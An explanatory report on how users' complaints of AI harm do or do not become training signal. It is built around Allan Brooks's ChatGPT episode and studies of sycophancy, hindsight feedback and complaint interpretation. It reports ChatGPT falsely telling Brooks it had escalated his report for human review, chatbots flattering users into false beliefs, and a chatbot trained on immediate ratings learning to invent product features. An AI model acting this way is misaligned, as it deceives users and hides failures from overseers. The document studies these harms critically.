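# Telling an AI system that it did harm: how users' accounts become training signal

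## What it means to give an AI system feedback about harm

Feedback about harm is what people tell an AI company, or the AI system itself, about something the system did that left them or someone else worse off. These systems are mostly chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use every week. Users can object in the chat, press a thumbs-down button, write to customer support or complain in public. Companies turn some of this feedback into training signal, which is data in a form that a learning procedure can use to change a model, such as a label, a score, a comparison or a corrected answer. An account, meaning a person's description in their own words of what a system did and how it affected them, has to be converted into such a form, and the conversion can go wrong in many ways.

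### One man's report

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, tried most of these routes in 2025. On May 6 he asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, and some 300 hours, the conversation produced a theory that numbers change over time, and Brooks came to believe that it could break the encryption that banks and governments rely on. He had doubts throughout. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next, reports that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. The episode ended when he presented the story to Google's Gemini as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that it was true near zero.

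Brooks then tried to report it. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reconstructs the exchange from the full transcripts, which Brooks let him read. Brooks typed that the matter needed to go to OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks was sceptical and asked whether that was true. ChatGPT answered that his language of distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT replied that multiple critical flags had been submitted and that the conversation was now marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". Milton (2026) quotes another line from the exchange, "You are being heard", in *Man vs. Machine*, a magazine profile of Brooks.

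None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged one. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler by email. He had worked at the company for four years, partly as a safety researcher, and still felt he had to ask. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the wording was so emphatic that he wondered whether the ability was new.

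Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. He offered the transcripts, described how ChatGPT had put the fate of the world in his hands and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency, and said he feared that others might not get out in time. After some back and forth with an automated screener, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He answered that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next message was about hallucination, the term for a model's confident false statements, and encouraged him to press thumbs down on any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts. Adler found no engagement with the details in the response.

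The Times investigation describes a later and better reply, apparently from a human, which admitted "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement in our systems". Milton notes that the sign-off had no surname. Brooks decided to sue when he read this message.

### Where an account can go

Brooks wanted OpenAI to fix ChatGPT for other people. Whether a report can do that depends on where it ends up: in the conversation where the person writes it, in the product's memory of that person, in the weights of a later model, or with a human reader.

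A complaint takes effect fastest within the conversation itself, because a chatbot's model produces each reply by continuing the text so far, including what the user has just written. After Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT produced apologies, contact details for a suicide hotline, and PDFs with names like "gaslighting log". These replies reached only Brooks and did not change the model that other people were using. The same mechanism probably explains the invented escalation, since a message confirming the report is a very likely continuation of a conversation about an urgent report.

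Earlier text in a conversation can also work against a complaint. The Times reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the transcript and asked for the next reply. Whichever part of the conversation the excerpt came from, both models encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. This was a small test on one conversation, but it is consistent with Gemini having helped Brooks when he brought it the whole story in a fresh chat. A fresh chat didn't always help, though. In an earlier attempt, with more leading prompts, Gemini had compared him to Einstein.

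ChatGPT can also carry information from one chat into the next. OpenAI released this memory feature in early 2025 (February according to the Times, April according to Milton) and switches it on by default. A complaint stored there could shape the same person's later chats until they delete it or turn the feature off. Memory gives the model more text to read without changing its weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Milton's statement that Brooks was unwittingly training ChatGPT to suit him is therefore true only in the everyday sense of "training". Support's advice about names and stored memories concerned only Brooks's own chats, so following it would not have protected anyone else.

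A user's account of harm can reach other users through the model itself only through training, which happens in stages. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* describes pre-training as taking trillions of words and having a computer find an equation that best describes the relationships among them. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve that prediction. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, each pairing a request with an answer that a person wrote or approved. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score (the reward), and the procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so companies commonly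 train a second model, the reward model, on human judgements and use its scores.

Training a model on users' ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, pointed out that users tend to like a model that tells them they are great. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

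A user's account of harm could enter training at either of the later stages, but someone or something has to convert it into a usable form first. For Brooks, whose transcript held more than 5,000 exchanges, that would mean identifying which reply was bad and what it should have been instead. The learning procedure can use a thumbs down on a single message, but that rating leaves out almost everything he had to say.

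Brooks's words may have been used for training anyway. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out, and the company's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among its sources. If the transcript was used, it included three weeks of excitement as well as the complaint at the end, and a method that looked for satisfaction in the text would find a great deal of it. What a model learns in training affects everyone who uses it until further training undoes it or the model is retired. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, so any lesson from Brooks's report now matters only if the company carried it into a successor.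 He could not look for it there, because models do not keep copies of what they learn from, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*; a conversation leaves only small shifts in a very large set of numbers.

That leaves a human reader, who can withdraw an update, add a filter, rewrite the instructions given to the model before every conversation, order new training or pay compensation, none of which text in a chat can do. These actions may affect one person or all users, and their effects last as long as the decision stands. In March 2025, two months before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a series of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants. "That got it on our radar", the company's strategy chief told Hill and Valentino-DeVries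 in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

Those emails seem to have been full of wonder, so a count of happy and unhappy users would have missed the warning in them. They worked as a warning because somebody with authority read them and found them strange, but they did not work well enough to spare Brooks. An account of harm can also be read without reaching anyone whose job is to act on it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action of September 2026, which alleges that staff at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. If the allegation is right, a stranger with no duty to pass on an account of harm may read it without the writer's knowledge.

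### Harm, and what people ask for when they report it

An AI system harms someone when its behaviour helps make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, whether or not they mind at the time. Different forms of harm can appear at different times, so a person can be worse off before they mind.

Distress is the easiest kind of harm to recognise. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR story, Brooks calls the episode the most traumatic thing in his life and describes shame and suicidal thoughts. But a false belief can feel wonderful. For much of May he thought he was a genius about to be rich, and the worst of the distress came when the belief collapsed. Anyone measuring harm by distress alone would have concluded that the harm began when he stopped believing.

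Dependence is a separate harm, in which a person finds it hard to stop using the system or lets it crowd out sleep, work and other people. It can happen even when everything the system produces is accurate. Brooks at one point spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and barely ate. James, a New York man who spent $900 on computer equipment to rescue what he believed was a sentient being, told NPR that he "got dopamine from every prompt".

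An AI system may also harm people who never used it. Brooks's eight-year-old told him in tears that he hated pi. Another member of the Human Line, the support group Brooks helped to found, lost his marriage after his wife came to believe she was talking to spirits through ChatGPT. The most serious claims are in lawsuits such as those covered in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, which allege that ChatGPT validated a man's belief that his mother was spying on him before he killed her and himself. These allegations are unproven, but they show why a feedback system built around the user's own chat window will miss some of the people with the most to report.

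Saying that an AI system harmed someone does not require a diagnosis. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, and Brooks rejects the point about cannabis. We can say that weeks of false assurance left him worse off without settling that dispute. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million users. NPR could not verify the estimate, which covers only a narrow part of what this report means by harm.

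People who report harm also want different things. In a correction, the user supplies the right answer (the encryption is not broken). In a preference, the user asks for something like shorter replies or a different form of address, without claiming that anything went wrong. In a complaint, the user says that the system did wrong and that somebody should answer for it. In a request for redress, the user asks the company to make good what happened. One message can do several of these things at once, but mistaking one for another has consequences. Brooks sent a complaint, which support first answered as a preference, with help on personalisation, and then as a correction, with advice about errors.

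Brooks sought redress in November 2025 by suing OpenAI and Altman. The lawsuit seeks damages, warning labels and a redesign of ChatGPT to reduce psychological dependency. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing him, lists the legal claims on its page *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition.

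### Six conditions for meaningful feedback

Feedback about harm is meaningful when a user's account leads to a change that addresses the harm, that the user would endorse, and that the user can find out about. A comforting reply does not meet this definition, and neither does an improvement the company would have made anyway. For feedback to meet it, someone has to notice the harm, describe it and find a way to report it. Whoever receives the report has to understand it correctly and make a suitable change, and the user has to be able to check what changed.

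Brooks took three weeks to notice that ChatGPT was misleading him. He suspected it repeatedly, but he asked ChatGPT itself, and the friends he sent screenshots to were enthusiastic. His older brother did see the problem, but by then Brooks trusted ChatGPT more.

OpenAI might have noticed the pattern without hearing from Brooks. Adler ran the company's own safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages, and Milton reports that 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement and 91 per cent flattered Brooks as unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI could detect the pattern but had left the signal "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The test shows that the pattern was detectable, but it is harder to establish from outside what OpenAI's live systems recorded in May and who saw it.

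The problems in Brooks's case came after he had described the harm. He said what had happened, how it had affected him, whom he feared for and which team should see his complaint. Few complaints will be clearer, so his case is a fairly good test of what happens to a complaint after it is sent.

Messages in the chat window did not reach OpenAI as reports, and the false confirmations that they had could easily have persuaded a less sceptical person than Brooks to stop there. The support address was real, but it led to generic replies, and nothing Brooks received suggested that his report had reached anyone with the power to change the model. He may not be alone. Paul Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, alleges in a complaint filed in May 2026 that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications he sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer. Brooks's account got through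 after he posted it on Reddit, where Times reporters found it and then showed the transcript to OpenAI.

Support then misread him at least twice, as described above. The later reply conceding a failure of safeguards is the only evidence that somebody at OpenAI understood the report as he meant it.

In August 2025 OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks in long sessions and released GPT-5, which was partly meant to be less sycophantic. It later said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 per cent, by its own estimate. These changes fit the harm Brooks described fairly well. But by then the company was hearing from many people, including reporters, and it has not tied any of these measures to his report. The fifth condition, that something changes as a result of the report, may have been met, but Brooks has no way of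 knowing.

If a company fixes a fault without telling the person who complained, other users are just as safe as if it had written back, and a silent fix is far better than a courteous letter with no fix behind it. But the person who complained cannot tell whether the fault was fixed. Brooks received a detailed account of flags, logs and human review, and it took a former employee's email to the company to establish that all of it was fictional. Without some way of checking, the person cannot know whether they would endorse the change, whether it missed the point, or whether they should write again. Even a firm legal duty to answer complaints would not solve this problem if the answer could be as empty as the first ones Brooks got.

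Brooks seems to have drawn the same lesson. His lawsuit asks for an independent monitor to audit OpenAI and for disclosure of the company's internal safety tests, both on a regular basis. In February 2026 the case joined a coordinated proceeding in California. By August the judge had got as far as approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

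## Whether people can tell that a system has harmed them

If OpenAI had asked Allan Brooks in mid-May to rate his conversation with ChatGPT, he might well have given it the highest score, despite his doubts. A company that relies on users to report harm also relies on them to notice it, and people notice some kinds of harm much more easily than others.

### When people notice

People notice some harms right away. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude who consulted it compulsively about legal trouble, parenting, and whether to shower or eat first, and who became distressed at the thought of hitting a message limit or losing a conversation. These users could feel that something was wrong, but they may not have known what to ask for. The obvious request, a higher message limit, would probably make the dependence worse.

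People notice other harm later, when they regret what they did. The same study describes roughly 50 cases in which users sent partners, relatives and exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many came back to tell Claude that the words hadn't sounded like them (the study's summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me"). By then, some recipients had rejected or blocked them.

People can also be worse off and never learn why. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. One participant thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot and attributed this to their own irrelevant questions. Another noticed that it never offered alternative ideas and concluded that they should have asked more open-ended questions. Both noticed a real difference but blamed themselves, so neither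 had a reason to complain about the chatbot. Participants reported more improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot but saw no significant difference in how helpful or reliable the two were.

Some harm is enjoyable while it happens. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot for three weeks. People with a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and felt better after the conversations than people with a neutral one. But they also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives outside the experiment.

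The same person can go through several of these in turn, as Brooks did.

Sycophancy is especially hard to notice because it need not involve any false statement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows this with a game in which participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Suppose a player guesses "multiples of four" and a sycophantic assistant offers 8, 12 and 20 as examples. These fit both the true rule and the wrong guess, so the player grows more confident without getting closer to the answer. The player can't point to a wrong answer from the assistant, because the problem is the examples it left out. In the paper's notation, the assistant draws its examples from p(d|h\*), the distribution implied by the player's hypothesis h\*, when the player needs examples from p(d|true process). Even a perfectly rational player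 who doesn't know this will become increasingly sure of h\*. In the experiment, players who saw random even numbers found the rule 29.5 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as players who got their examples from a standard GPT model, whose examples also inflated players' confidence.

### How users rated Claude

The largest body of evidence on what people notice also comes from Sharma and colleagues, two of whom listed Anthropic as their employer. They study what they call disempowerment, in which someone believes false things, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what a person values or did next, so the researchers mostly graded the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds.

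- Reality distortion potential arises when Claude could give someone false beliefs, for instance by answering "CONFIRMED" to a user who suspects that relatives and intelligence agencies are watching them.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user asks Claude to settle a moral question, such as whether a boyfriend is manipulative, and so gives Claude's values a chance to override their own.
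- Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over a personal decision, or the wording of a personal message, and does whatever comes back.

A system can have the potential to disempower people without harming them. The researchers compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Whether that disempowers the patient depends on how the doctor behaves.

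Their main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations. When they checked Opus's grades against human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level of the human grade. That is reassuring, but it isn't a strict test on a four-level scale.

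Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. When Claude put a user's grasp of reality at risk, it did so far more often by agreeing with what the user already believed than by inventing facts. Users mostly asked for that agreement and then built on it.

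The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened. They found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no realised distortion of value judgments in this sample. All these figures are probably too low, because the method catches only what users reveal within the same conversation. It misses, for example, someone who sends a disastrous message and never opens the chat again.

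To find out what users thought of such conversations, the team took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the sample as a whole. Some of those conversations may have done users good, so this doesn't yet show that people like being harmed.

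The ratings of realised harm are more informative. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs scored above the baseline, while those in which users had acted or made value judgments against their own values scored well below it. The researchers' explanation is that people know when they regret something but can adopt a false belief without realising it. Nobody can believe something while regarding it as false, so a person who has been misled and still holds the belief has nothing to report. In the December sample, most users who had acted on false beliefs continued to believe them, even after losing money or relationships.

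Some of this split comes from how the researchers found the cases. Opus identified regretted actions largely from expressions of regret, and adopted beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Users who express regret will tend to press thumbs down, while users who make such remarks will tend to press thumbs up. Both groups leave out people who regretted a message without saying so, or who came to doubt a belief a month later. So the study gives good reason to think that ratings follow recognition of harm more closely than harm itself, but it doesn't show how closely.

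Sharma and colleagues list other limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. All the data came from one company's product, and people who press the rating buttons may differ from people who don't. The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during 2025, most sharply around June, and the team could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

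High ratings for risky conversations matter much more if they affect training, so the team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Opus generated 3,600 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, and the researchers kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated 32 answers to each, and the researchers used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from groups of increasing size. Larger groups select more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. The proportion of disempowering answers among those selected stayed about level as the groups grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model had favoured such answers as users' thumbs ratings did.

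That is better than the raw ratings suggested. It also means that this reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly for harmlessness, offered little protection against answers of this kind. The result depends on artificial prompts and a noisy grader, Opus, which sometimes gave different verdicts on answers that seemed no different. When two answers gave the same advice, it sometimes passed only one of them because that one ended with something like "but you know best".

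### Experiments on agreeable chatbots

The Claude data don't show what the same people would have thought of a less agreeable answer, but experiments can. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done, and found that they did so about 50 per cent more often than people did. The Decoder quotes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was wrong. The top-voted human answer on Reddit explained that the lack of bins means you take your rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate. Across 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models' answers supported the writer 51 per cent of the time.

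The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict against them. In another, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the version published in *Science*, with 801 participants, some of whom believed that a human had written the reply.

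After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had used the non-sycophantic one, an increase of 25 per cent. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, against 50 per cent in the sycophantic one. Yet people in the live study rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People rated a reply more highly when they believed a human had written it, but this belief did not change how much the reply influenced them.

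These experiments compared sycophantic chatbots with disapproving ones, so participants may simply have disliked being told off. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live study, the team heard only one side of the 800 quarrels and did not know who had been in the right, so some of the participants who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to be. The live study is therefore stronger evidence that sycophantic answers influence people than that they influence people for the worse.

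Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with the first problem by building a neutral chatbot, using a second pass through the model to remove any leftover validation. In their choice experiment, 500 American adults each described a personal situation and had a short exchange with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. So people seem to have some sense of which kind of chatbot they are talking to, and almost half preferred one that wasn't sycophantic.

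The three-week experiment shows how hard this kind of harm would be for a person to notice. It had 1,364 participants, and those who talked to a chatbot did so 12 times, about situations in which uncritical support might do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, and its emotional well-being did not differ. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. But if the difference is real, hardly anyone who lost a fifth of a point would know it, because people cannot compare their own three weeks with three weeks spent talking to a different chatbot. A channel for individual complaints would therefore not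 pick up such a harm.

The preference for flattery is also not universal. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a pair of large user studies on everyday tasks, found no significant difference, on a number of measures, in how participants responded to a standard chatbot and to more sycophantic versions of it, or in how often they changed their opinions. One possible reason is that the standard chatbot already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one benchmark, which left less room for a difference. Another is that people care much less about validation when they want help with a piece of writing than when they are discussing their marriage. The choice of model also matters. Ibrahim's team used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and more recent systems may flatter less, although what people enjoy hearing probably changes more slowly.

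### Asking again when the outcome is known

If people often can't judge an answer when they read it, a company could ask them later, after they have seen its consequences. This is called hindsight feedback. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to a bad adviser to see what happens is hard to justify, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences instead in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation).

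They start from what the user actually gets out of the advice, which they define as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, r is how good that is for the user given their preferences θ, and γ discounts later outcomes. A user who rates an answer immediately has to estimate U from their current beliefs about the world, which the chatbot has just influenced. With hindsight, the estimate uses states drawn from a world model, which predicts what would happen next. The researchers can leave the chatbot's statements out of the world model's input, so that the chatbot gains nothing by making overly optimistic claims.

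In an invented example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the sets on offer has it. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot claims that a set has 8K and the shopper is 90 per cent convinced, the purchase looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to them, and they are pleased. If the chatbot is honest, they buy nothing and the score is 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the lie. Once the shopper learns that the set lacks 8K, the lie scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for honesty.

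In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and served as the world model. It talked to a smaller chatbot, decided what to buy, learned the outcome and then said which of two such interactions it preferred. The team trained the chatbot on ten thousand of these comparisons, and trained a second version on comparisons that the shopper made before learning the outcome. As the second version trained, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of its advice fell below zero. It had learned to claim features that the products did not have. Training on comparisons made after the outcome was known raised both satisfaction and the real value of the advice.

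The team then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating. They rated again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the team used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
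|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight judgements | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People's first ratings did not show which chatbot was the better adviser. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, these ratings had no significant correlation with how well people had actually done, whereas for the other chatbot they did. This suggests that training on immediate approval can both make the advice worse and make people's ratings a poorer guide to which advice is bad.

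*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed people who acted on a chatbot's answers in daily life and reports that they often revised their first ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance. This suggests that people may at first rate fluent answers too highly. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users during use, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also notes that actions such as returning an item or cancelling a booking can reveal a problem that the user could not see at the time.

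Simulated consequences are useful in fewer cases than the table might suggest. The simulation could look up a television's resolution in a product list, but no list records what happens after someone leaves their husband on a chatbot's advice. The world model would have to guess, and its guess could be wrong even though the chatbot cannot influence it. A model biased towards users' views of their husbands could simulate a divorce that leaves the user happy, and reward the advice that led to it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need something more elaborate. Even in the shop, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so someone whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out.

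Time alone does not provide hindsight either. By the third week of May, Brooks had experienced two weeks of consequences, but he still believed in the theory and needed evidence that could count against it.

### Whether it is paternalistic to call a welcome conversation harmful

Anthropic's users gave a thumbs up to conversations that researchers regarded as risky, and most of the people in Ibrahim's choice experiment picked the chatbot that worried the experimenters. A sceptic can fairly ask who gets to call this harm. Adults consult horoscopes and confide in friends who always agree with them, and feeling understood has some value in itself. If a company overrides its users' approval with its own idea of what is good for them, it takes over the judgment it says it is protecting. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system which substitutes its own value judgments for the user's may disempower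 that user, however good the intentions. They also allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

One reply is that the standard is still the person's own judgment, as they would make it once informed. This standard works well for the shoppers, who wanted 8K resolution and found out that they hadn't got it. Most of those who had been misled would agree that the chatbot served them badly. The standard also works for Brooks, who kept asking for the truth, so anyone who says that false reassurance harmed him is judging ChatGPT by what he asked for.

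It is less clear how much a person must know to count as informed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a modest way of informing people. They had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with a chatbot and showed some of them a label warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The label made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, but it did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make up with the other person. Knowing in general that a chatbot flatters people is evidently not enough to undo the effect of the flattery, so a user who has read such a warning and still approves of the conversation may approve because of that effect.

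More specific information might work better, such as the other person's side of the quarrel or a sample of what a blunter adviser would have said. The participants who chose among three chatbots had samples, and most still preferred the sycophantic one, but they did not know about the effect on their social lives. Many people, if told about a drop of a fifth of a point, might decide that feeling understood was worth it. If they would, the informed standard implies that the conversations did not harm them on balance, and researchers who adopt that standard should accept that conclusion.

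A deeper problem is that conversations with a chatbot can change the values people use to judge those conversations. A woman might leave her partner after months in which a chatbot called him toxic, and be glad of it a year later. Even if she knows every relevant fact, the chatbot may have strongly influenced how she feels about leaving, and more facts won't reveal how much. Asking people beforehand what they want from a chatbot would help, because they could later compare the outcome with their own answers. But people also change their values for good reasons, so it would be odd to always let their earlier answers override their later judgment.

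In practice someone, usually the company, has to guess what an informed user would say. The guess is easiest to defend when it leads to asking the user. Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could check in with users from time to time. If a user says they are still happy with a decision, their judgment should normally be accepted. Where nobody can ask, a claim that the user was harmed is well supported if the user was wrong about something checkable, or if the system failed to do what the user asked. Much of what the study graded as value judgment distortion potential meets neither test. If someone asks whether their partner is manipulative and gets a confident yes, the advice may be good, bad or neither, and a transcript with only one side of the story will rarely show which.

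The charge of paternalism does not apply when the harm falls on somebody else. In the experiments on quarrels, when a participant decided not to apologise, the other person in the dispute lost out. However well informed the participant was, their approval of the conversation could not settle whether it had harmed that person, who had no conversation to rate.

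## What a complaint in ordinary words leaves open

Suppose a woman spends an evening telling a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and the next morning she types "Talking to you made me feel worse". She has noticed a harm and reported it, which many people never do, and software may flag her message as a complaint. But anyone acting on it would still have to guess most of what she meant.

### What the sentence leaves out

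She doesn't say whether one reply hurt her or forty friendly replies kept her awake and angry until two in the morning. The word "talking" suggests she means the whole evening, in which case each reply may look harmless on its own.

Even if she pointed to one reply, it might have been long, taken her side, got a date wrong and ended with a question, and any of these could be what upset her.

Her standard is also unclear. She may think the reply was false, or unkind, or good advice that she hadn't asked for. She may also feel worse even though the chatbot did nothing wrong, as Allan Brooks did after Gemini's sceptical answer about his theory.

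People can know that a reply was bad without knowing what a good one would have been. If the chatbot took her side too readily, it could instead have defended the sister, asked what the sister would say, declined to judge, or suggested going to bed.

Finally, she doesn't say whether she wants the change only for herself or for everyone, including people who were happy with the old replies.

### Guessing the cause

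A company, or the chatbot itself, could treat the complaint as evidence and work out what probably caused it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 per cent of the conversations that leave people worse off do so because the chatbot was too blunt, 30 per cent because it refused to help, 20 per cent because it agreed too readily and 10 per cent because it made a factual error.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on these probabilities. We multiply the probability of each cause by a likelihood, which is the chance that this cause would produce the evidence, and then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

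P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

If people type "Talking to you made me feel worse" equally often whatever the cause, we multiply all four probabilities by the same number, and dividing by their total restores the original figures. Bluntness stays at 0.4 and over-agreement at 0.2. The reader knows that something went wrong but has learned nothing about the cause.

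Now suppose the chatbot asks her what she wanted from it, and she says she hoped to hear whether she was being unfair. That answer would be common among people the chatbot had agreed with too readily and rare among people who had found it blunt.

| Cause | Before the answer | Likelihood of the answer | Product | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntness | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
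| Over-agreement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Error | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.26, and 0.16 divided by 0.26 is about 0.62. After one answer, over-agreement is now roughly four times as likely as bluntness.

A system that skipped the question would assume it had been too blunt, since that was the most likely cause at the outset, and become warmer. It could do that without agreeing more, but the easiest way for a chatbot to seem warmer is to disagree less. If the real problem was that it agreed too much, the woman would now get even more agreement, become surer that her sister is wrong, and keep the quarrel going. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate agreeable chatbots highly, so her complaints may stop anyway, and anyone counting complaints would conclude that the change had worked.

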